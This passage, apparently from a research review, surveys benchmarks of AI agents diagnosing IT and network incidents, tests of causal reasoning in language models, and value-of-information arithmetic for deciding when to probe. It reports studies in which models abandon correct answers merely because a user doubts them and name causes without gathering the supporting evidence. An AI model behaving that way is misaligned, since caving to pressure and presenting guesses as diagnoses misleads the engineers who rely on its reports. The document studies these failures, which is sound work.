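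This comparison puts Flow-of-Action at a slight disadvantage. In the original design, the alert includes the fault type, which is used to select a suitable procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would give away much of the answer, and the general procedure ran in 69 of the 90 cases on Luna. Flow-of-Action did beat every simple harness on one of the eight datasets. Bi and colleagues also never removed the fixed steps from an agent to see whether its accuracy rose, so they have a plausible mechanism and a consistent pattern but no direct test.

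Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Raising it from medium to the maximum for Luna, and to one step below the maximum for Sol, led agents to run more queries and look at more components. They gained only 2 to 4 points of accuracy and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. At maximum effort, Luna's SQL agent took 52 actions per case instead of 30, and it first queried the true cause at step 22 instead of step 17. Replacing Luna with Sol gained 14 to 18 points with fewer queries. Neither change made agents much more likely to look at the true cause at some point. Sol did better mostly because it recognised the cause when it saw it.

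The stronger model, Sol, was also more consistent. Codex on Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs on the same 90 cases. Luna switched between solving and failing about a third of the cases across runs, compared with 7 to 8% for Sol. If two harnesses are each run only once on a weak model, their ranking could easily reverse on the next run.

### Kubernetes incidents and telecom networks

Two other benchmarks of 2026 give lower scores, each for its own reason. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) contains 59 Kubernetes incidents, and an agent has to list every component that independently caused the failure. If it misses one, it scores 0. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct:

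score = true causes on the list / all components on the list

On Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, an agent that finds the only cause but also wrongly blames two other components scores 1/3. An agent that always finds the cause but always blames one extra component averages 50%, so the score is not the share of incidents diagnosed correctly. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6%.

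Longer investigations did not lead to higher scores here either. At launch, GPT-5.5 scored 46% with 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% with 83. Agents that kept looking tended to add components to their diagnosis that were misbehaving at the same time but had not caused the incident. Jha's *ITBench* reports that agents resolved 11.4% of such incidents on the older benchmark behind ITBench-AA. That figure counts resolved scenarios, so the gap between 11.4% and 56.2% does not measure progress.

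*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check because its telecom network problems come from real maintenance work. Fifteen engineers, each with about twenty years' experience, turned past cases into 126 diagnosis tasks. The agent types commands to routers, firewalls and other devices from several manufacturers and receives recorded replies. It has to identify every fault in the case, along with the device and exact part affected.

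| Diagnostician | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 81.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% |
| HermesAgent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% |
| HermesAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% |

The experts needed 40 to 60 minutes per task. The agents did worst on network interfaces that someone had switched off, where none got more than 11% right. The benchmark has 60 such interfaces spread over 28 tasks, so an agent that finds one and stops will often score nothing. In 19 tasks, the command that would have shown the fault directly was unavailable. Codex solved 7 of these without the command and 14 with it restored, while Claude Code solved 14 either way.

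### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right component without having established that it is the cause. Lu and colleagues saw this in the maps that agents drew, and other researchers have since measured it by comparing the evidence an agent looked at with the evidence it would need.

Wang and colleagues listed the facts that would confirm each fault. In one shop incident, the currency service had stopped receiving calls because Kubernetes was selecting only programs labelled "production", and the currency program lacked that label. To confirm this, an agent has to see that the service has no programs behind it, which label Kubernetes requires, and which labels the program has. It may get the last two facts separately or from one settings file. An agent that checks the required label but not the program's labels can name the fault correctly, but it has confirmed only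 half of the mismatch.

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of all shop cases and 29.4% of train-booking cases, close to half of its right answers. But Qwen3-14B, a small model, collected all the evidence it needed and still gave a wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of shop cases.

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, ran a similar test on data pipelines, the chains of steps that turn raw records into reports. In their main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million, and no error appears. An early step is supplying the previous day's exchange rates, and the mistake passes through payments and revenue to the dashboard. Two agents blame the exchange-rate step. One inspected the rates and the payments and followed the chain between them, while the other read only the dashboard and a log and then guessed. Kwok and colleagues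 count a right answer as a lucky guess if the agent inspected fewer than half of the objects on the accepted path.

Seven commercial models found the right cause 48% of the time on average, and 18% of their right answers were lucky guesses by this definition. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 14.8%, so better models reduce the problem only slightly. The type of symptom matters more. When the fault produced an explicit error, 75 of the 326 right answers across all models tested lacked support. When the only symptom was a wrong number, as on the dashboard, all 105 right answers had support. An error message can name the broken column, which lets an agent copy the name without tracing the fault. A wrong number doesn't identify the column, so agents that didn't trace the fault presumably got it wrong.

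OpenRCA 2.0 (2026), a set of 500 new incidents, has a verified path for each one. Agents named a correct service in 76.0% of cases and followed a verified path in 61.5%. The rates from the other three benchmarks depend heavily on how much evidence the researchers required:

| Benchmark | Evidence required | Right answers that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| DataTrace, seven models | Half of the objects on one accepted path | 18% |
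| Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 | Every confirming fact, by any accepted route | about 49% (shop), 43% (train booking) |
| CTBench, Codex with GPT-5.5 | Every command on the experts' list | 78% |

The CTBench figure is the least reliable as a measure of guessing. Yan and colleagues allow only one list of commands per task, so an agent that learned the same thing with a different command counts as lacking evidence. Cloud-OpsBench allows alternatives, and when its creators audited 100 incomplete runs, they found only five in which the agent had proved the cause by a valid route they had missed. Of the rest, 73 stopped at a symptom, and in 22 what the agent had seen still fitted rival explanations.

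Those 73 runs are better than guesses. If a certain log line almost never appears without a certain fault, its likelihood ratio is high, and an experienced engineer might also stop there. But the engineer who has to repair the system still doesn't know which setting to change. The 22 are pure guesses. If the same share held for GPT-5 alone, about 7% of its answers on the shop cases would be correct by luck.

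### Objections to the benchmarks

Some incidents can't be solved from the data provided. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* makes this criticism of OpenRCA, and although Traversal is a vendor with its own product to promote, independent work supports it. Bi and colleagues found no evidence of the fault in about one in ten of the incidents they screened, all from published datasets that other researchers use as they stand. The audit in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* probably understates the problem, as the paper acknowledges, because it gave a model the right answer and asked it to find supporting evidence. A model that knows the answer can often build a case for it from data that would fit another suspect equally well, and an agent's failure to find that answer is then counted as the agent's error. Low scores on OpenRCA are therefore partly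 due to the benchmark's data.

Other incidents are too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the datasets that researchers had been using. Bi and colleagues sum up this paper and a later audit by saying that simple rules, or guesses that ignore the telemetry, score well on some of these datasets. One reason is that in RCAEval, another of the eight datasets, the testers injected faults into only five services per system, so a random guess among those five is right 20% of the time. NSigma put the right component first in 59% of the RCAEval cases in RCAtlas and in none of those from ITBench. On all 90 cases, Fang and colleagues' rule-based method scored 33.3%, less than half of Codex's score. Easy incidents therefore weaken claims about particular datasets more than they weaken the evidence that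 agents can diagnose.

The remaining objection is that injected faults differ from real ones. Tests with injected faults usually have one cause, and the agent usually gets the right time window, whereas an on-call engineer may face several contributing causes and no clear start time. The mix of faults is also artificial, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't match how often each fault occurs in practice. Agents can also find traces of the injection itself. In ITBench-AA, some models blamed the program that the testers had used to cause the failure, which was scored as a mistake even though the program did cause it. Bi and colleagues deleted such traces so that no case would reveal its answer.

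It's unclear whether all this raises or lowers the scores. Obvious injected faults, such as a missing password, may be easier than real ones, but others are harder. When Wang and colleagues slowed the train-booking application with an injection tool, every component could look healthy and the tool left no clue behind. GPT-5 solved none of those cases, though it solved 88% of the easy ones and 89% of the medium ones. CTBench, whose tasks come from real maintenance, gives low scores, but it also has the strict rule about multiple faults. No researcher has yet settled the question by running the same agents on injected and real incidents from one system under one rule.

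### One team's use in production

Reports from companies describe real incidents rather than artificial ones, but rarely include a success rate. In one, the engineer who set up Claude as first responder for build and test failures at Anthropic describes a night when a colleague told him that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning, and judged it safe to switch the feature off. The colleague did, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the rules skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

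In one respect this is better evidence than a benchmark score, because the team removed the suspected cause and the symptom went away. An agent can't run that test on recorded telemetry. Claude also gets help there that benchmark agents don't. It starts every investigation by reading a log of past incidents and their causes, and for one class of bug it has a 617-line guide that the engineer built while solving a case with Claude. In the fastest cases it names the root cause within 4 minutes. The engineer doesn't say how often its first diagnosis is wrong, and he is writing on the blog of the company that sells the product.

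## Whether models can tell correlation from cause in controlled tests

An agent that blames the wrong service may be unable to tell cause from correlation, or it may have that ability but fail to use it among thousands of log lines and failed queries. More training might fix the first problem, while a better harness or a better question might fix the second. Researchers try to tell the two problems apart by using small causal problems that leave out most of the complexity of a live system.

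### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds. Suppose a company's engineers sometimes respond to an incident by rolling back to the previous version of the software.

- **Association:** do incidents with a rollback recover more often than incidents without one?
- **Intervention:** if the engineers rolled back every time, would more incidents recover?
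- **Counterfactual:** this incident recovered after a rollback. Would it have recovered without one?

The following invented records of 1,000 incidents show how far apart the answers can be. "Recovered" means within an hour.

| | Rolled back | Not rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents (500) | 200 of 400 recovered (50%) | 30 of 100 recovered (30%) |
| Mild incidents (500) | 95 of 100 recovered (95%) | 320 of 400 recovered (80%) |
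| All incidents | 295 of 500 recovered (59%) | 350 of 500 recovered (70%) |

The bottom row suggests that rollbacks do harm, since recovery is 11 points lower with them. Yet rollbacks did better among severe incidents and also among mild ones. Severity is a common cause here: it prompts engineers to roll back, and it also makes recovery less likely. The adjustment formula removes its influence:

P(recovery | do(rollback)) = sum over severities of P(recovery | rollback, severity) × P(severity)

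The "do" marks an action that someone takes regardless of circumstances, as opposed to one that an observer happens to see. Half of all incidents are severe, so:

- with a rollback every time: 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 72.5%
- with no rollbacks: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 55%

Rolling back therefore raises recovery by 17.5 points. The raw 59% was lower because severe incidents made up 80% of the rollbacks, whereas the formula weights them by their share of all incidents.

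The calculation is right only if severity is the sole common cause of rollback and repair time, and the rollback did not change severity. If experienced engineers both roll back more and repair faster, and nobody recorded who was on call, the true effect can't be calculated from this table. Statisticians call an effect *identifiable* when the causal structure and the observed data together determine it.

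Knowing an intervention's average effect may not be enough to tell whether a particular incident would have recovered without it. Among severe incidents, 50% recover with a rollback and 30% without. If every incident that would recover without a rollback would also recover with one, then a severe incident that recovered after a rollback had a 60% chance of recovering anyway. If no incident would recover both ways, the chance was zero. Diagnosis requires answering this counterfactual question, because a root cause is a fault whose removal *would have* prevented the symptoms.

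### Written questions

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, uses small causal graphs and a few probabilities to pose yes-or-no questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. GPT-4 answered 62.0% correctly at the time, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), while guessing would get about half right. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on 9,866 newly generated questions.

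Clarke and colleagues doubt that the rise reflects causal reasoning. In many CLadder questions about an average effect, the answer depends only on which of the first two probabilities is larger and whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A model that used this shortcut on the rollback records would compare 59% with 70% and conclude that rollbacks do harm. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using superficial features of the text. When the researchers deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

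The high scores also did not carry over to CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, where the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% there. Its score complicates the argument, because models that had learned the same shortcuts should also have scored above chance. Clarke and colleagues have good evidence that a high CLadder score does not establish causal reasoning, but less evidence about how the models get high scores.

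Corr2Cause contains no numbers, which makes it harder to pass with a numerical shortcut. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced it with more than 200,000 items. Each item lists which variables correlate, and under what conditions, and proposes a causal claim. The model must decide whether the claim follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If no unrecorded cause is at work, A and B must both cause C, because any other arrangement would make A and B correlate. Now suppose A and B correlate, but not once C is taken into account. C might cause both, or one might cause the other through C, so "C causes A" doesn't follow.

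On Corr2Cause, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.29 at recognising causal claims that follow from the stated correlations, against 0.20 for random guessing. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports 0.66 for OpenAI's o3-mini with one prompt, and 0.84 with the work split into four prompts. The o3-mini prompts spelled out the steps of a standard algorithm for the task and GPT-4's did not, so part of the gain came from the instructions. The result shows that a reasoning model can carry out a causal procedure it is given. Earlier models trained on Corr2Cause were more brittle, and one fell from 0.95 to 0.55 when the items were reworded.

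### Analysing data without knowing the answer exists

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) sets a task closer to an analyst's job. Claude Opus 4.8 led the six agents compared in the July version, as the AI Accelerator Institute reported. The current version compares twelve, and Opus 4.8 ranks eighth on the main exam.

A program draws a causal structure at random, generates data from it, and has a language model write a story around it. The agent gets the story and the data and can write and run code. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody measured it. The agent has to state which recorded variables it must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation, or whether the effect can be estimated at all.

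Every agent recovered the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly, but they differed in judging what that structure allowed them to conclude. On questions with a definite right answer, including those where the right response is to decline, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the realistic exam and 90.4% on a harder one. Gemma 4 26B scored lowest, with 59.2% and 47.4%. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually by relying on an instrument. An instrument is a variable, like the subsidy, that influences the supposed cause and affects the outcome in no other way. Without further assumptions, it only narrows down the size of the effect. Some agents answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

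Claude should likewise have declined to name a cause from Palcuie's graph alone. Extra noise in the CausalDS measurements hurt numerical estimates much more than it hurt these yes-or-no judgments. That is mildly encouraging for diagnosis, where choosing the right cause usually matters more than measuring its effect precisely.

### Finding causes by experiment

Developmental psychologists test causal learning with a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. Either blicket turns the machine on under the OR rule, while the AND rule requires both. The agent could put one object on or take one off at each step, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets.

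Eight objects give 2⁸ possible sets of blickets, and with two possible rules there are 512 hypotheses. The researchers counted how many hypotheses each step eliminated and compared the agents with a program that always took the step expected to be most informative. The program needed about as many steps for AND rules as for OR rules. The agents found OR rules fairly reliably but often missed AND rules, and their trials were much less informative than the program's. Some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, sometimes eliminated fewer hypotheses than an agent acting at random.

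To test how well models interpret trials, separately from how well they choose them, GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the program's ideal record. All of the models improved on the AND rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to perfect, although it was poor at collecting evidence itself. GPT-4o still favoured OR with complete evidence. Adults also favour OR, but four-year-olds don't. When the researchers had models first list many hypotheses, treat them as equally likely and try to eliminate them, the performance gap between the two rules disappeared.

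In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested people and newer models on a four-object version. A trial counted as solved only if the person or model got both the objects and the rule right.

| | AND rule solved | OR rule solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
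| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models trail the "top" human explorers, but that group included only people who had answered everything correctly. GPT-5 solved more AND cases than the average adult, and its successful runs took 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. So by 2026, the preference for OR was a weakness of particular models.

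*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated organisms. Each had 20 genes with invented names and one hidden fault. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, such as blocking or boosting a gene, before naming the fault and proposing a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Changing a gene downstream of the fault can compensate for it, so a successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis is correct.

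In organisms where experiments could separate the true fault from a rival, agents ran at least one experiment that did so in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models the record of one real session for each of 43 organisms, with varying amounts of help in reading it.

| What the model received | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
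|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible causes, and the result each cause predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
| The whole record, the two causes and their predictions | 0.88–1.00 |
| The whole record and the two causes | 0.51–0.74 |
| The whole record only | 0.37–0.77 |
| No record: the model ran its own experiments | 0.09–0.58 |

Performance dropped most when the models had to work out for themselves what each cause would produce, which an investigator must know to calculate a likelihood ratio. When both causes predicted practically the same result, making the evidence useless for choosing between them, the models recognised this in only 30% to 53% of cases. Otherwise, they mostly picked the cause whose prediction was slightly closer to the observed result.

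The models' replies to the whole record could be at most 1,024 tokens long, which left little room to work through a network of 20 genes, and the study's newest models are no longer current. But the gap between the second and third rows of the table also appeared with records from a different model.

When an agent had both boosted and suppressed the causal gene, it diagnosed correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% when it had tested the gene in only one direction. Testing in both directions may help, or agents that already suspect the right gene may test it more thoroughly. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations.

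### Judgments that change with the question

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports tests on 454 short cases, run between 2025 and January 2026, in which some claims were sound and others contained a causal trap. At the simplest level, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the sound claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 40%, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted them all. Each figure is based on 50 claims. Sonnet would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that contained only traps.

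Chang's summary describes models giving in to social pressure, but his results show little of it. Most models' answers barely changed when a user argued for the flawed conclusion. Telling each model that it was probably wrong and should think again, whatever it had answered, had a much larger effect.

| Model | Right at first | Correct answers dropped | Right after being doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
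| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

Sonnet could do the task, answering correctly 96.7% of the time, but it abandoned three quarters of its correct answers without any new evidence. An engineer who asks "are you sure?" learns little if the model then changes its answer. The newest model in the table changed its answers much less often.

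Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, found a similar effect with newer models. Okumura gave four of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, business findings that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. In an academic framing, the models withheld the causal claim in 91.7% to 100% of trials. When the prompt asked for practical advice on the same findings, they withheld it in only 6.7% to 18.3%. Adding one sentence that asked them to reconsider the causal relationships raised the rate to between 71.4% and 100%.

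Okumura concludes that the models were capable of caution but the request for advice suppressed it. His data support this, but the right response was to withhold judgment in every scenario, so a reminder that made models hesitate about everything would have scored just as well. Chang's results show that prompts to reconsider can have this effect.

### Reciting or inferring

Sceptics argue that a model that links smoking to cancer is repeating what it has read, without reasoning about the cause. Leban and colleagues call this the "causal parrot" problem. Some test results count against this view. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. If the grass is wet, for example, learning that it rained should make it less likely that the sprinkler was running, an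 inference called explaining away. GPT-4o and Claude made this inference, but Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 didn't. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* covers more than 20 models and 11 such tasks, and most of the models followed the rules of causal inference more closely than people did.

Models can't succeed by recalling facts when the answer is drawn at random. No text records which two objects a program has just picked as blickets, or the structure behind a new CausalDS story, so GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra must have worked those out. They may still have used learned templates, which can achieve a lot, as CLadder shows, and they may have read how to solve blicket puzzles, which are well known. The evidence most strongly suggests that strong models infer causes in small, well-posed problems, but do so less well when they have to build the causal model themselves.

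### What a good score predicts

A model that scores well on these tests will probably weigh two explanations properly when someone names both and asks which one the evidence favours. The scores are much weaker evidence that it will think of the second explanation unprompted, because most of the tests supply the candidates or limit them to a short list. Nobody had told Claude that a lost cache was a possibility. An on-call engineer's request is also more like Okumura's request for advice than like his academic question.

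Overall rankings also carry over poorly. GPT-5.5 came eleventh of twelve on the realistic CausalDS exam and Gemini 3.1 Pro came third, yet GPT-5.5 was well ahead of Gemini on the Kubernetes incidents of ITBench-AA. Much of the difference on CausalDS came from GPT-5.5's poor numerical estimates, and finding a broken component rarely requires estimating numbers. On the questions with a definite right answer, the two were nearly level, at 81.0% and 78.7%. Their causal judgment was therefore similar on the exam even though their diagnosis results differed, but two models are too few to measure a relationship.

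## How to calculate what one more probe is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation would favor one cause over another, but not whether the observation is worth the time it takes. Customers keep getting errors while an investigator runs another query, but they may get errors for much longer if she repairs the wrong thing. The *value of information* is how much her expected loss falls if she sees a probe's result before choosing an action. Expected loss is the average loss over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

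value of information = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss of the best action after seeing the result

net value of the probe = value of information − cost of the probe

If the net value is positive, she should probe before she acts. If it is negative, she should act on what she already has.

### The lost cache in minutes

Suppose again that requests and errors have risen together, and the investigator suspects that either demand rose or the servers lost their cache. Suppose also that the outage lasts 10 more minutes with the right repair and 60 with the wrong one, because the team has to notice that it failed and start again. Reading the cache hit rate takes 2 minutes. As before, the hit rate falls in 95% of outages caused by a lost cache and in 10% of those caused by higher demand.

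At even odds, acting at once takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 minutes on average, whichever repair the agent chooses.

If she reads the hit rate first, she salvages the cache when the rate has fallen and adds servers when it has held steady. In 200 such outages, 100 with each cause, her choices come out like this:

| | Servers lost the cache (100) | Demand rose (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate falls, so she salvages the cache | 95 right | 10 wrong |
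| Hit rate holds steady, so she adds servers | 5 wrong | 90 right |

She is right 185 times and wrong 15 times, so the average outage lasts (185 × 10 + 15 × 60) / 200 = 13.75 minutes. The probe adds 2 minutes, which makes 15.75.

*Perfect information* would tell her the cause for certain. She would always choose the right repair, and the outage would last 10 minutes.

| What she does first | Average outage | Saved compared with acting at once |
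|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 35 minutes | – |
| Rereads the request graph | 37 minutes | −2 |
| Reads the hit rate | 15.75 minutes | 19.25 |
| Learns the cause for certain, at no cost | 10 minutes | 25 |

Checking the hit rate is an imperfect probe, but it saves 21.25 of the 25 minutes that certainty would save, before subtracting the time the check takes. Rereading the graph takes 2 minutes and saves none, because it leaves her odds even.

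### Regret and the clairvoyant

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) works out this calculation for business decisions. The decision maker lists the available actions, the possible states of the world, the experiments she could run and their possible results. She assigns a probability to each state and a loss to each outcome, which measures how bad it would be for her. For every possible result, she finds the action she would choose after seeing it. She then averages the losses from those actions over the results and compares the average with the loss of acting now.

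They also define *opportunity loss*, or regret, as the difference between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded, given the truth. In the cache case, the right repair has a regret of 0 and the wrong one a regret of 50 minutes. The expected regret of acting at even odds is therefore 25 minutes, which equals the value of perfect information. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that the two are always equal, since knowing the truth removes exactly this regret. The investigator therefore doesn't need to know how long the outage will last, only how much longer the wrong repair would make it.

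The method needs the probe's cost and the action's consequences in the same unit. Money is the obvious choice, but Raiffa and Schlaifer also describe a clinic director who is testing a new drug and measures both the cost of the trial and the benefit of the drug in patients cured. Here, the unit can be minutes of outage.

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard argues that to value information, a decision maker has to consider the consequences of events as well as their probabilities. Claude Shannon's measure of information, from communication theory, depends only on probabilities. Howard points out that by this measure, losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. The paper is reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

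In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, which brings an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Howard then calculates how much the company would gain if a clairvoyant revealed one or both of the unknowns. Knowing its own cost would add only 1/96 to its expected profit. Knowing the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling it, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs. The rival's bid is worth more to know because the company can then bid just below it, or stay out if the contract looks unprofitable, whereas knowing its own cost only lets it adjust its bid a little. Knowing both adds 29/96, which is more than the sum of the separate gains, so the value of several probes can't be found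 by adding up their individual values.

No real probe can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer. Howard compares this limit to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine that engineers measure real ones against. In the cache case, the limit rules out any probe that takes more than 25 minutes, however accurate it is.

Some recent work on language-model agents uses the same idea to decide when to ask the user a question. Earlier methods often made the agent ask whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level. *Value of Information* (2026) replaces that rule with the calculation above. In its example, an agent can partly infer a traveller's preferences from past flights. If it asks about every preference, it annoys the traveller, but if it asks nothing, it may do something the traveller didn't want. A fixed confidence level can't balance these two problems, because an agent that is 70% sure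 of both the seat and the date would treat them alike, though a wrong date is far worse for the traveller.

### Why a free probe can't hurt, and when it is worthless

Suppose a probe uses no time, money or other resources. If an investigator runs it and ignores the result, her expected loss is the same as if she hadn't run it. If she instead chooses the action with the lowest expected loss given each result, she does at least as well by her own estimate, because the action she originally preferred is still available. Averaged over all the results, her expected loss therefore can't rise.

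The argument relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the probabilities she might hold after the probe, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the one she holds now. If she starts at even odds, the hit rate has a 52.5% chance of falling, which would raise her probability of a lost cache to 90.5%, and a 47.5% chance of holding steady, which would lower it to 5.3%. The average is 0.525 × 0.905 + 0.475 × 0.053 = 0.50, her starting probability. She can't expect the probe to move her probability in either direction, so if she ignores the result, she can expect to do exactly as well as before.

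If the same action is best after every possible result, the probe can't change what she does. The value of information is then zero, and any delay or expense makes the net value negative. Rereading the graph is the simplest example, but a probe can also change her confidence a lot and still have no value. Suppose she starts out 95% sure that the servers lost their cache. A steady hit rate would lower that to 51%, but salvaging the cache would still be the better choice, and a fall in the rate would only strengthen the case for it.

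*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this distinction into the Ask2Decide benchmark. An agent has to produce a plan from a brief and some records, while a human operator holds notes with facts that appear in neither. The benchmark treats the plan as an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute how much worse the plan could turn out if a given fact stayed unknown. This regret is the value of asking about the fact, so nobody has to judge subjectively whether a question was good. The benchmark also includes control facts that leave the plan unchanged, so an agent that asks about everything gains nothing from those questions.

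The proof holds for a consistent decision maker, one who updates by Bayes' rule and judges outcomes by the same losses before and after the probe. It also assumes that the probe doesn't change the system, but some probes do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reaction to being doubted in Chang's tests showed that language models aren't always consistent decision makers.

### The range in which a probe is worth its cost

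The hit rate was well worth reading at even odds, and worthless to an investigator who was already 95% sure. To find where the change happens, let p be her probability, before the probe, that the servers lost their cache. She has three options, with these expected outages in minutes:

- add servers at once: 10 + 50p
- salvage the cache at once: 10 + 50(1 − p)
- read the hit rate and follow it: 10 + 2 + 50 × [0.05p + 0.10(1 − p)] = 17 − 2.5p

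Reading the hit rate beats adding servers when 17 − 2.5p is less than 10 + 50p, which means p is above 7/52.5, or about 13%. It beats salvaging the cache when p is below 43/47.5, or about 91%.

| Probability of a lost cache | Best action without the probe | Outage if she acts at once | Outage if she reads the hit rate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Add servers | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| 20% | Add servers | 20.0 | 16.5 |
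| 50% | Either | 35.0 | 15.75 |
| 80% | Salvage the cache | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 95% | Salvage the cache | 12.5 | 14.6 |

On these figures, Claude's advice to add servers without checking further would have been justified only if the probability of a lost cache was below 13%. Palcuie might reasonably start with a probability above 91% and go straight to repairing the cache. If an agent can read the hit rate while an engineer is still preparing the repair, the probe adds almost no delay. The range in which it is worth taking then widens to between 9.5% and 94.7%, and outside that range no reading could change the choice.

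Doctors face the same problem. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) asked when a doctor should test a patient for a disease, treat without testing, or do neither. The disease corresponds to the lost cache, and the treatment to the repair that salvages it.

When no test is available, the doctor compares treating with not treating, as *The threshold model revisited* explains. Treatment brings a net benefit to a patient who has the disease and a net harm to one who doesn't. The two options are equally good when the probability of disease equals

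treatment threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

A test splits this threshold into two. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the test is positive in a patient with the disease, and *specificity* is the probability that it is negative in a patient without it. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the formulas in a form equivalent to this one, where the cost of the test includes any harm it does to the patient:

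testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × harm + cost] / [(1 − specificity) × harm + sensitivity × benefit]

test-treatment threshold = [specificity × harm − cost] / [specificity × harm + (1 − sensitivity) × benefit]

The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, treats without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and otherwise tests and lets the result decide. With a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.90, a benefit and a harm of 50 minutes each, and a test that takes 2 minutes, the formulas give the thresholds of the cache case, 7/52.5 and 43/47.5. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the same result with likelihood ratios. If the test itself has no downside, the doctor divides the odds at the treatment threshold by the likelihood ratio of a positive result to get the lower limit, and by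 the likelihood ratio of a negative result to get the upper limit. In the cache case, the threshold odds are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratios are 9.5 and 1/18, so the limits are odds of 1 to 9.5 and 18 to 1, which are the 9.5% and 94.7% above.

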